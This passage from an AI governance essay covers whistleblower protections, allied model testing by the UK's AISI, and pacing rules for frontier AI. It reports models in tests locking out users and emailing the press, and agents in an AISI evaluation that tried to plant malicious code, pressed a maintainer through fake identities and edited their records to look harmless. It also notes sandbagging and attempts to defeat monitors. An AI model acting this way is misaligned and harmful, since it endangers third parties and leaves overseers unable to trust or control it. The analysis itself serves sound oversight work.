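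Trevor Murray's case shows how long such disputes can last. The bank UBS fired him in 2012 after he complained of pressure to skew his research. He sued under a financial whistleblower law with a similar burden of proof. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 2024 on what employees have to prove, and in 2025 an appeals court ordered a new trial. Few cases take this long, but an AI researcher who reads about one may decide not to report a problem.

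The relief available under SB 53 is better suited to a fast takeoff because a judge can order it temporarily once there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The federal bill borrows procedures from an aviation law that gives investigators 60 days and lets them order an employer to reinstate a worker before the case ends. Two months is too long for some takeoffs, but it is much better than waiting for a trial.

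Legislatures can set up these protections without knowing when advanced AI will arrive. SB 53's protections took effect within a year of the bill's introduction. The federal bill would use existing offices and sets no later start date, so it would apply as soon as the president signed it. It also defines the technology that companies must secure relative to the state of the art at the time, so the definition won't go out of date as a computing threshold does. If advanced AI is decades away, the protections will still help people who report ordinary lawbreaking. They can also lead to unfounded complaints and leaks of trade secrets. Under the federal bill, an employee could take confidential technical information to any of the 535 members of Congress, few of whom have secure ways of handling it.

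Employees are more useful as witnesses when a breach is easy to recognise. An engineer can check whether a company is using more than 30% of its computers for research, but whether it has failed to respond appropriately to a danger is a matter of opinion, and a nervous employee can always find a reason to doubt their own. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that if penalties were harsh, whistleblower protections and interviews might be enough to verify limits on how companies use their computing power, though it still favours auditors with extensive access inside the companies.

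Interviews could make up for a small number of insiders. Insiders can easily keep quiet when nobody asks, but lying to a federal investigator is a crime. Suppose officials interview ten of the 20 people who know about a breach, and each has a 30% chance of revealing it. If their answers are independent, the chance that at least one reveals the breach is 97%, compared with 33% if officials wait a year for any of the 20 to come forward. Officials need to know whom to interview, so interviews work best when the rules are simple and officials have a list of the staff who run the computers.

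### AI systems as informants

As AI systems do more of the research, they may be the only witnesses to some misconduct. In tests, they have sometimes reported it without being asked. Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that when testers gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing, control of a computer and instructions to act boldly, it sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police.

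How often models report misconduct depends heavily on the set-up. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested models in staged cases of misconduct and found that reporting rates varied widely between model families. Telling a model to act morally raised the rate substantially. A more complex task lowered it, as did more tools and a detailed workflow. A developer could therefore reduce reporting by changing a few instructions, perhaps without intending to.

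A thousand copies of a model are also much less useful than a thousand employees, because the copies share the same training. If one overlooks a problem, the others probably will too, so *n* in the formula might be closer to one than to 1,000. A misaligned model's reports would be particularly unreliable, because it might conceal its own misconduct or falsely accuse its developer. Whistleblower laws don't protect models either, and a developer that dislikes a model's reports can retrain it.

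Even honest models would create a serious burden with false reports. Suppose AI monitors read 100,000 research sessions a month, of which ten contain serious wrongdoing. If they report 90% of the real cases and wrongly report 1% of the rest, officials receive nine true reports and about 1,000 false ones. Checking them at an hour each would take six or seven full-time staff, which a government could afford. If automation multiplied the number of sessions by 100, the government would need more than 600 staff. Outsiders could also plant forged documents to make a model accuse an innocent person.

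Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, ruled out unauthorised whistleblowing by the model for the time being. The company thought Claude's judgement was not yet good enough and society had no arrangements for handling such reports. This rule is sensible for a model that might email a newspaper, but a law could authorise a much narrower channel, limited to a few events such as an escape from a test environment or an attempt to disable monitoring.

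Someone would have to control that channel. If reports go only to the developer, managers can ignore them. OpenAI's staff, for example, continued the evaluation in June despite an alert. If reports go straight to the government, officials gain an informant inside every AI company and perhaps inside its customers' private work, and a future president could use that access against critics. A safer arrangement would send each report to a named employee and a sealed copy to an independent body, which could open the copy if the employee complained or a serious incident followed. The employee would have legal protection and could judge whether the report made sense. But sealed copies may go unread until after the damage, and in a fast takeoff the employee would have to sort through thousands of reports in time to act on the few that mattered.

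## Scrutiny by allied governments

A president who controls the domestic regulator has much less control over civil servants in London or The Hague. Most countries have no frontier developers to regulate, so their main influence over frontier AI is through *allied checks*, the scrutiny of a friendly country's developers or government.

Checks by allied governments rely mostly on cooperation, so they are easier to start than verification between rivals, such as the American and Chinese audits in Plan A. They are also easier for the side being checked to end. Rivals expect each other to cheat, so their inspectors need firm rights and equipment that works without trust.

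### Who can withdraw access

In this table, the home government is that of the country where the developer is based.

| What an ally can do | What gives it access | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model before release | Agreement with the developer | The developer or its home government |
| Test a model with published weights | Anyone can download it | Nobody |
| Share intelligence | Agreement between governments | The home government |
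| Inspect a company's sites | Consent or a treaty; the ally's own law for sites on its territory | The developer or its home government; for sites in the ally's territory, the developer can move |
| Set conditions for selling in its market | The ally's own law | The developer can leave the market |
| Withhold chips, equipment or sites | The ally's own law | Neither, but buyers can look elsewhere and the home government can retaliate |

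A home government can suddenly cut off access to a model. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to pull back its Mythos model, according to *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, an opinion article in The Bulwark. Even the National Security Agency lost access, although its analysts had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in classified American networks. British testers were running Mythos 5 by late July, so any interruption for them was short. But since the administration was willing to cut off one of its own intelligence agencies, it could easily do the same to an ally.

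The EU has a firmer basis for access. Its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, fine the developer and order the model off the European market. A developer can avoid this by not selling in Europe, and the Act gives the Commission much less power over a model that the developer never sells.

A few allies have the strongest position because they supply chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. The United States cannot repeal a Dutch export rule, but it could withhold American parts, because ASML makes the light sources for these machines in San Diego. A serious dispute would hurt both countries, so this leverage is better suited to bargaining than to frequent use.

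### The British tests

The best record of an ally testing American models comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. It took about a year to produce its first results and studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak path for models to find.

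On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy in every completed run.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company's network. But the same conditions did not help GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to withstand attack for much longer.

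AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched it. The public learned the result about two weeks after the launch. AISI had no power to delay the release, whatever it told OpenAI privately. OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical" for hacking ability, and AISI's test supported that rating. A foreign test would matter more if a company had given its model too low a rating.

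According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents in one of the institute's own evaluations in July took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. The evaluation was a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models, and the actions occurred in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst case, a Mythos agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several fake identities it had created to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge,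 and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

AISI accepted part of the blame. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and some of its instructions wrongly implied that the agents had to go beyond the task's intended scope to solve it. Nobody was monitoring the evaluation as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

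AISI could act that quickly because it controlled the machines, but it does not have that control over a model running inside OpenAI or Anthropic. The incident also shows that each additional institute with unfiltered models adds a place from which an agent could attack third parties.

The report is still good evidence that a foreign tester is hard to silence, since it embarrassed two American companies and AISI itself. In September AISI published another unwelcome finding, that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But AISI needs the companies' permission for its next test, and outsiders cannot tell whether that affects what it publishes.

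### Joint tests, warnings and declarations

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. Later that year, their institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model with published weights, and found it less capable at hacking than leading American closed models. AISI has also signed agreements with several other governments, most recently with Australia in May 2026 and Germany in June.

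A wider group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has concentrated on testing methods. In its 2025 exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The participants were more interested in learning how to test agents than in how particular models scored. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026. Common methods make it harder for a company or its home government to dismiss an unwelcome result from another country as a quirk of the test.

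Allies can also issue warnings without access to any company. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned publicly that frontier models would be capable of large-scale cyberattacks within months. The Bulwark gives shutting down a regional power grid as an example. The Zero Energy results, which came about five months later, fit the warning but don't confirm it, because breaking into one simulated network is not a large-scale attack. The network was well secured, but no security team was there to respond. Improving security in response to the warning makes sense on any timeline because it also keeps out human criminals, but it doesn't restrain developers.

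The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, includes requests to developers. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries that signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The declaration remained open, and a day later Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

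Developers that signed the declaration promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. This is its most valuable commitment, because many laws overlook internal models. But the declaration sets no deadline for it and names nobody to check it. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk." The signatories also want rapid alerts about serious incidents, but they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing them. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

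Google signed the Dumfries House Principles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. A British-based foundation drafted the ten principles for responsible development in about two months. In 2027, Britain chairs the G20, which includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister has promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). G20 leaders usually hold their summit late in the year, which could be after a superhuman AI researcher arrives.

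### Ready early, but slow to act

AISI's agreements and ASML's position already give allied governments some checks, which would be available even if advanced AI arrived next year. New institutions would take much longer to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and it came into being in July 1957. At that pace, an AI agency proposed in January 2027 would start in August 2030.

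Allied governments need time to coordinate their use of existing powers. The United States began restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Japan's matching rules took effect nine months later, in July 2023, and the Dutch rules followed that September, almost eleven months after the US restrictions began. It took this long even though all three governments already had export-control offices and wanted broadly the same thing.

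Withholding chips would also take time to have an effect. If a company's computing power were doubling every year and its suppliers cut it off completely, it would have about 6% less than planned after a month and half as much as planned after a year. Withholding chipmaking machines would take even longer, because factories could keep using the ones they have. This leverage could change a company's plans during a ten-year takeoff, but in a takeoff of a few months the company could use the chips it already owned.

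Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length roughly doubles in the five months it took to produce Zero Energy. If it doubled every month, it would grow 32-fold in that time, and AISI's test would probably be too easy before it was ready.

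Allied governments may also be testing models that lag behind the most capable ones. A company could use a model internally for months, then give AISI four days with it just before release. If the company withdrew that access, AISI could still test models with published weights. AISI found that two recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Given AISI's doubling time for task length, the best public closed models would by then handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the open models could, and internal models might be further ahead. AISI cautioned that its finding did not predict whether open models would match the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

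AISI has begun testing whether it can defeat the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. The results stay useful longer than those from a test of one model, because a company may use the same monitoring system for several generations of models. These tests also give a foreign government some knowledge of internal deployment without requiring it to test every internal model.

### Closer cooperation between institutes

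IFP recommends that national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on technical means of verifying what companies are doing, which would not require a treaty. If AISI lost its access, an institute in Canada or Japan might still have its own, although a single order from the US government could end access for all of them. The institutes could reduce the risk of losing access by asking for contracts with a notice period, so that a developer could not cut them off immediately when it wanted to hide something.

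The main objection is that more access means more leaks. If ten institutes each had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%. Klaus Fuchs, for example, went to Los Alamos with the British mission during the Second World War and gave the Soviet Union details of the atomic bomb. But American staff at Los Alamos leaked secrets too, so excluding the British would not have kept the project secure.

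A tester rarely needs a copy of the weights, since it can query the model on the developer's computers. One institute could also run the most dangerous tests and share only the results. This would reduce the number of places where a leak or an incident like AISI's could start, but everyone would depend on that institute's competence.

### Coalitions of middle powers

A Canadian government workshop brought together about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives in March 2025. In their report on the workshop, *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that if the leading AI powers will not cooperate yet, other governments should lay the foundations for agreements those powers could join later. They also write that artificial general intelligence could be as little as one or two years away. The report came out in 2026, at least nine months after the workshop,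 so on its shortest timeline much of the available time had already passed.

A more ambitious plan would have middle powers build advanced AI themselves. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) announced a call for this by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others. They fear that countries without frontier models or the hardware to train them will have to choose between dependence and weakness. A coalition that started now would be unlikely to reach the frontier by 2027. It could reach it if advanced AI is 10 or 20 years away, and the staff it trained would be useful as inspectors in the meantime. The coalition would also add another competitor to the race, which is a serious drawback if racing is the main danger.

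Coalitions are prone to free-riding. British taxpayers fund AISI, but every country can read its published results. Free-riding matters little for testing, which is cheap compared with the damage a cyberattack could do. It matters more for sanctions, because a country that withholds equipment loses sales, possibly to a competitor elsewhere, while other countries share the extra safety. The coalition would have to agree in advance to share such losses, which is another reason it would take time to set up.

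### A seat in the project, or a veto

Allies could also join a single project that builds the most advanced AI. In the boldest designs, the members would concentrate most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure sites, and each member could monitor the work and halt it. Members would see internal models during development, so their information would stay current.

A promised veto can give an ally very little control. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against another country without each other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945. A 1946 American law cut Britain off from most nuclear information, and Britain gave up its veto in January 1948. The arrangement for American Thor missiles in Britain from 1959 was stronger, because a British and an American officer each had to turn a key before a launch.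 The equivalent for AI would be chips that need regular authorisation from several governments, but installing them would take years.

The obvious objection to giving several governments a say is that it causes delay. If each of five members has a 90% chance of answering within a week, independently of the others, the chance that all five answer in time is 59%. With ten members, it is 35%. Requiring every member's approval to stop a project would therefore be dangerously slow in a fast takeoff.

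The members could instead let any one of them order a week's pause and require a majority to extend it. The project would then pause as soon as its most worried member wanted it to. If ten members each raised one false alarm a decade, the project would lose about a week a year.

Many Americans would object that any such delay helps China. The strength of that objection depends on the length of the delay. One critique of Plan A put the American lead at about eight months. Delaying a release by four days for testing would use less than 2% of that lead, while a three-month consultation would use more than a third. Pauses that apply only to the allied project would be harder to justify if the lead shrank to a few weeks.

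Allies also help maintain the lead. IFP wants stronger controls on American and allied chipmaking equipment partly because a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage automated research. The Dutch and Japanese governments could ask for something in return, such as a standing right to test models in internal use. They have more bargaining power now than they will once Chinese companies can make equally good machines.

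## Rules that tighten as capabilities speed up

A legislature can pass a mild AI rule now and write into the same law what would make the rule stricter, so it does not have to decide in 2026 how strict the law should be in 2028. Army planners and water engineers have developed ways to do this for plans that must last for decades.

### Assumptions and signposts

RAND developed assumption-based planning in the early 1990s to help the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) explains the method. Planners start with an existing plan and list the assumptions whose failure would force them to change it. They work out which of these could fail within the planning period and choose *signposts*, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption weakening. Then they look for shaping actions, which help the assumption hold, and hedging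 actions, which prepare for its failure. Dewar's later book of the same title gives the example of an unreliable car that has to get someone to a dinner date. Taking the car to a garage is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour about borrowing theirs is a hedging action.

Opening the licensing agency at the end of 2029 assumes that most of the takeoff will happen after that. If measurements show that AI research is accelerating, that is a signpost that the assumption is failing. Slowing the research would be a shaping action, and giving an official the power to halt a model before the agency opens would be a hedging action.

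Shell used signposts when considering a gas platform costing billions of dollars. Its plans relied on an informal European limit on Soviet gas, which a reforming Soviet leadership might end. The planners therefore identified possible reformers to watch for, including Mikhail Gorbachev. They also hedged by cutting the platform's cost and declining to buy other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, Shell could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier. One success proves little, and Dewar and colleagues concede that no short-term test can prove that a planning method works.

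A signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake. It should also give enough warning. If an action would take longer to work than the warning allows, Dewar and colleagues advise planners to consider acting immediately. For AI, this can be put as a formula. Suppose that a capability becomes dangerous at level *H* and doubles every *D* months, and that a safeguard takes *L* months to start. The trigger must then fire by the time the capability reaches

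*H* ÷ 2^(*L*/*D*).

Suppose the danger begins when models can do tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. If time horizons double every four months, Congress would have to pass the SAFE AI Act, which has an 18-month delay, when models could do 7-hour tasks for it to take effect in time. If they double every two months, Congress would have to pass it when models could do 20-minute tasks. Models have probably passed both levels already. If the law and staff were in place and the safeguard took only one month to switch on, the government could wait until models could do tasks of 118 to 140 hours, depending on the doubling rate. Governments can therefore wait for a signpost before using a power only if they have already created that power. They would also need better tests, because METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons that long.

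Dewar and colleagues recommend examining each assumption's failure separately to keep the work manageable, since ten assumptions can fail in 1,023 combinations. For AI, examining failures separately could miss a fast takeoff that also comes with little warning, which is worse than either alone. Robust decision making can test such combinations.

### A pathway for AI

In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) added a diagram, like a metro map, that shows which measures the government could switch to when its current one no longer meets the plan's objectives. Each measure reaches this point at its "sell-by date", which depends on how the climate and the economy develop. A trigger specifies when to make the switch. They tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies fresh water to much of the Netherlands.

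The researchers estimate that existing policy would be enough for about 30 years. Raising the lake's water level by 10 centimetres would work until the 2050s without new infrastructure. Raising it by 1.1 metres in spring would work beyond 2100, but would require major construction. The government does not need to start building yet, but it can already adopt planning rules that keep the larger rise possible. The researchers also suggest that people with different political outlooks could agree on the first measure, though they would prefer different later ones. They make many simplifying assumptions and present the case only as an illustration.

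A similar pathway for frontier AI might look like this:

| Step | Enough for as long as | Sign that it is failing | Prepare in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Officials can act after a report and before serious harm | AI research runs 50% faster than its old rate | Approval powers and trained reviewers |
| Approval | Reviewers keep up with new models, including internal ones | The average wait for a review exceeds a month | Auditors inside companies and legal limits on pace |
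| Limits on pace | Companies comply and foreign rivals stay behind | Auditors cannot account for a company's computing power, or the lead shrinks to a few months | An international agreement and equipment to verify it |

The map also needs a direct route from notification to limits on pace, without approval in between. If research suddenly accelerated, reviewers might never catch up, and a government that tried approval first would waste the time it had left.

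Dutch planners can tolerate large errors in estimates of how long a measure will last. Haasnoot and colleagues consider it enough to know that it will last about 50 years, with 40 as the minimum and 60 as the maximum. Notification rules for AI might last one year or 40, so a government has to schedule the next step by triggers instead of dates. The researchers warn that trends are hard to detect in rare events such as extreme river flows, because these vary so much naturally, and easier to follow in gradual changes such as those in land use. Serious AI incidents are also rare and irregular, so research speed may be a better signal to use as a trigger.

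### Limits on pace, with and without a trigger

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, short of a permanent halt. On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, because society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they argue that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone.

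The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the attack led OpenAI to pause its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the world might have to pace AI development.

IFP found the term "pacing" vague and proposed an if-then version. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, it would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers, making models safer or helping society withstand misuse of AI. Under this rule, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP hopes that people who disagree about where AI is heading could agree on a threshold, since those who think AI will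 never reach it would expect the rule never to apply. But IFP has not proposed any thresholds, and people are likely to argue most about those.

Other rules need no trigger because they become stricter automatically when progress speeds up. In August the AI Futures Project suggested that companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days. The table shows the ratio of the newest model's time horizon to that of the newest model the rule would allow, assuming the rule itself does not slow progress.

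| Time horizons double every | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | Nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.4 |
| 4 months | 1.08 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| 2 months | 1.2 | 2.0 | 23 |
| 1 month | 1.4 | 3.9 | 512 |

A nine-month-old model is almost as good as a new one if progress is slow but far behind if progress is very fast, so the rule holds research back just when the danger is greatest. In practice the gap would not reach a factor of 512, because researchers with older tools would make slower progress.

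The AI Futures Project argues that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself could therefore accept the rule. This is true of people who expect models to improve slowly or who think AI contributes little to research. It is less true of someone who expects AI to speed up research greatly without much danger, because at a four-month doubling time they would have to give up the newest tools for ones that can handle tasks only about a fifth as long.

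The nine-month rule also delays the point when a model is capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor's goals. Companies could still sell a new model immediately, so the public might get to use it before the developer's own researchers did. That would give society more time to adjust.

Short waits achieve much less. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposal with the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Researchers lose little during a wait because they can keep using the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hopes that pacing might add a year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposal would not. Extrapolating their results to a nine-month wait would be unwise, because the delay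 per day of waiting already falls from 2.6 days for the 14-day wait to 2.1 for the 60-day wait.

The rule would also be hard to enforce. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, and whether to exempt safety testing. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected that it is hard to say when training ends. A company might update an old model every week and argue that its nine months had started long ago. The commenter also worried that capabilities would build up without feedback from real use about whether the models were aligned. Public release would provide some of that feedback, but customers would not see how a model behaves when it does AI research.

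### A pause, compute shares and a ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project proposed three other options in August. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. Companies could generate training data in advance, and their staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. The project sees a pause mainly as a stopgap while the government sets up a better system.

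According to the project, the US government could order such limits at once, with "essentially no further preparation". Some readers disagreed, and one argued that no existing statute clearly authorises limits on pace and that a new law and its detailed rules would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Both may be right, because Congress can vote quickly in a crisis even if there are no auditors or workable definitions yet.

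The second option sets minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes. That leaves 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would not have to separate safety work from capabilities work, because a company that used the safety share to improve its models would have to publish the results for its competitors to use. But the company might refuse to use its best methods in research that it has to publish. The project would therefore start the safety share at about 5% and raise it later, and would allow some secrets at first. When it modelled the full shares, it assumed that published safety work would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of computing power on them.

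The project expects fixed shares to slow AI progress mostly while models are relatively weak, although the extra time would be more useful once models are more dangerous and can also help with safety research. According to its model, the nine-month rule allows faster progress at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones.

Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a later version of the idea in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and independent auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of that computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

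The third option is a ceiling on risk. Several outside organisations would examine each company and estimate the chance that its work will cause an existential catastrophe. In the project's example, the average ceiling is about 1% per company per month. If *n* companies each run a monthly risk *r* for *m* months, and the risks are independent, the total risk is

1 − (1 − *r*)^(*nm*).

If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk is about 42%, close to the 40% that the project thinks regulation could achieve while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project puts the risk of a full-speed takeoff at 75%. It acknowledges that its ceiling is high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

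The ceiling would tighten automatically if faster research made each month more dangerous. But a monthly limit allows the total risk to grow over time. If the same three companies each stayed at 1% a month for three years, the total would be 66%. A government that wanted to reduce the total risk by slowing AI down would have to lower the monthly ceiling as well, or set a limit for the whole period.

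The AI Futures Project would prefer this system to the others if competent assessors ran it, because it rewards companies for making AI safer as well as for slowing down. But the group has serious concerns that the estimates would be subjective, that companies would press assessors to lower them, and that an ill-intentioned government could use them to punish a company it disliked. METR's existing risk report on frontier companies contains no numerical estimates, so the assessors would have to develop much of the method while AI was changing quickly.

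### When a trigger should fire

A current dispute over Anthropic's safety policy shows how hard it can be to agree that a trigger has been met. The policy's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report, published the same week, as evidence that it already had. METR's central estimate is about a doubling, but the margin of error is wide, so both readings are possible.

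More measurement may not resolve such a dispute in time. METR's report came out 12 weeks after its team arrived at Anthropic, and a capability that doubled every month would grow about sevenfold in that time. The AI Futures Project likewise argues against waiting until everyone agrees that AI has automated coding, because AI may have passed more dangerous milestones by then.

A law could instead state how much doubt is acceptable. Let *p* be the probability that AI has crossed the threshold, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing a real crossing. Waiting has an expected cost of *pM*, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Acting is therefore better when

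*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If a miss would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the government should act once the probability of danger exceeds 10%. The harm from a false alarm, *F*, is fairly small for a brief pause but enormous for a ten-year halt, so the same evidence can justify the pause and not the halt.

Companies can also game the measurements. They could train a model to do badly on tests of AI research, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on such tasks and checking how it had been trained before. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing common limits on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. He concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture progress made after the first stage of training. In *Analysis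 of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add that a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text poorly and so look weaker than it is. They still consider perplexity limits better than nothing.

Triggers based on public models take effect late because companies use new models internally before releasing them. To avoid this delay, auditors would need to test internal models, but Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. Another reader of the August post pointed out that a company could withdraw such access once the findings threatened to limit its training. Bank examiners, by contrast, have access guaranteed by law.

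Forecasts can't replace measurements in deciding when a rule should tighten. Using METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers had thought too fast. A rule that followed even the scenario's timetable would have tightened five months late.

Some of the people who designed these rules no longer want to wait for a trigger. In August, the AI Futures Project's staff all wanted aggressive pacing once AI reached roughly the Automated Coder level, but they disagreed about starting earlier. By 1 December, Lifland was calling for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

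### Filing responses in advance

Even when everyone agrees that a trigger has fired, they may not know what others will do. Isaak Mengesha argues in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* that this uncertainty discourages people from acting. He cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players stopped contributing to a common defence when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold was.

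Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company but cannot improve itself. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan in advance, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps, such as a cloud provider waiting for a government order while the government expects the provider to act first.

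Filing a plan takes little effort, so some organisations would promise things they could not or would not do. To discourage this, participants could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The bond would have to exceed what a company could gain by carrying on, which might be billions of dollars if it were close to building a superhuman AI researcher. An independent party would also have to decide whether the trigger had been met, or the company could keep both its bond and its model by disputing the measurement.

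Mengesha recognises that the panel might choose the wrong scenarios and that a full registry could create false confidence. Regular exercises would help expose plans that exist only on paper. A basic version needs only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and those exercises, so a few companies and agencies could start one without waiting for a law.

### Who may loosen a rule

Rules that can only tighten become a problem if advanced AI is decades away. If a trigger has a 10% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in 20 years is 88%. With no way to loosen the rules, the country would probably end up with emergency restrictions because of a false alarm.

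Companies should not decide for themselves when their safeguards change. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has proposed letting developers lower their required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. This protects a careful company from losing to a careless one. But if every company had such a clause, one careless developer could allow all the others to lower their safeguards.

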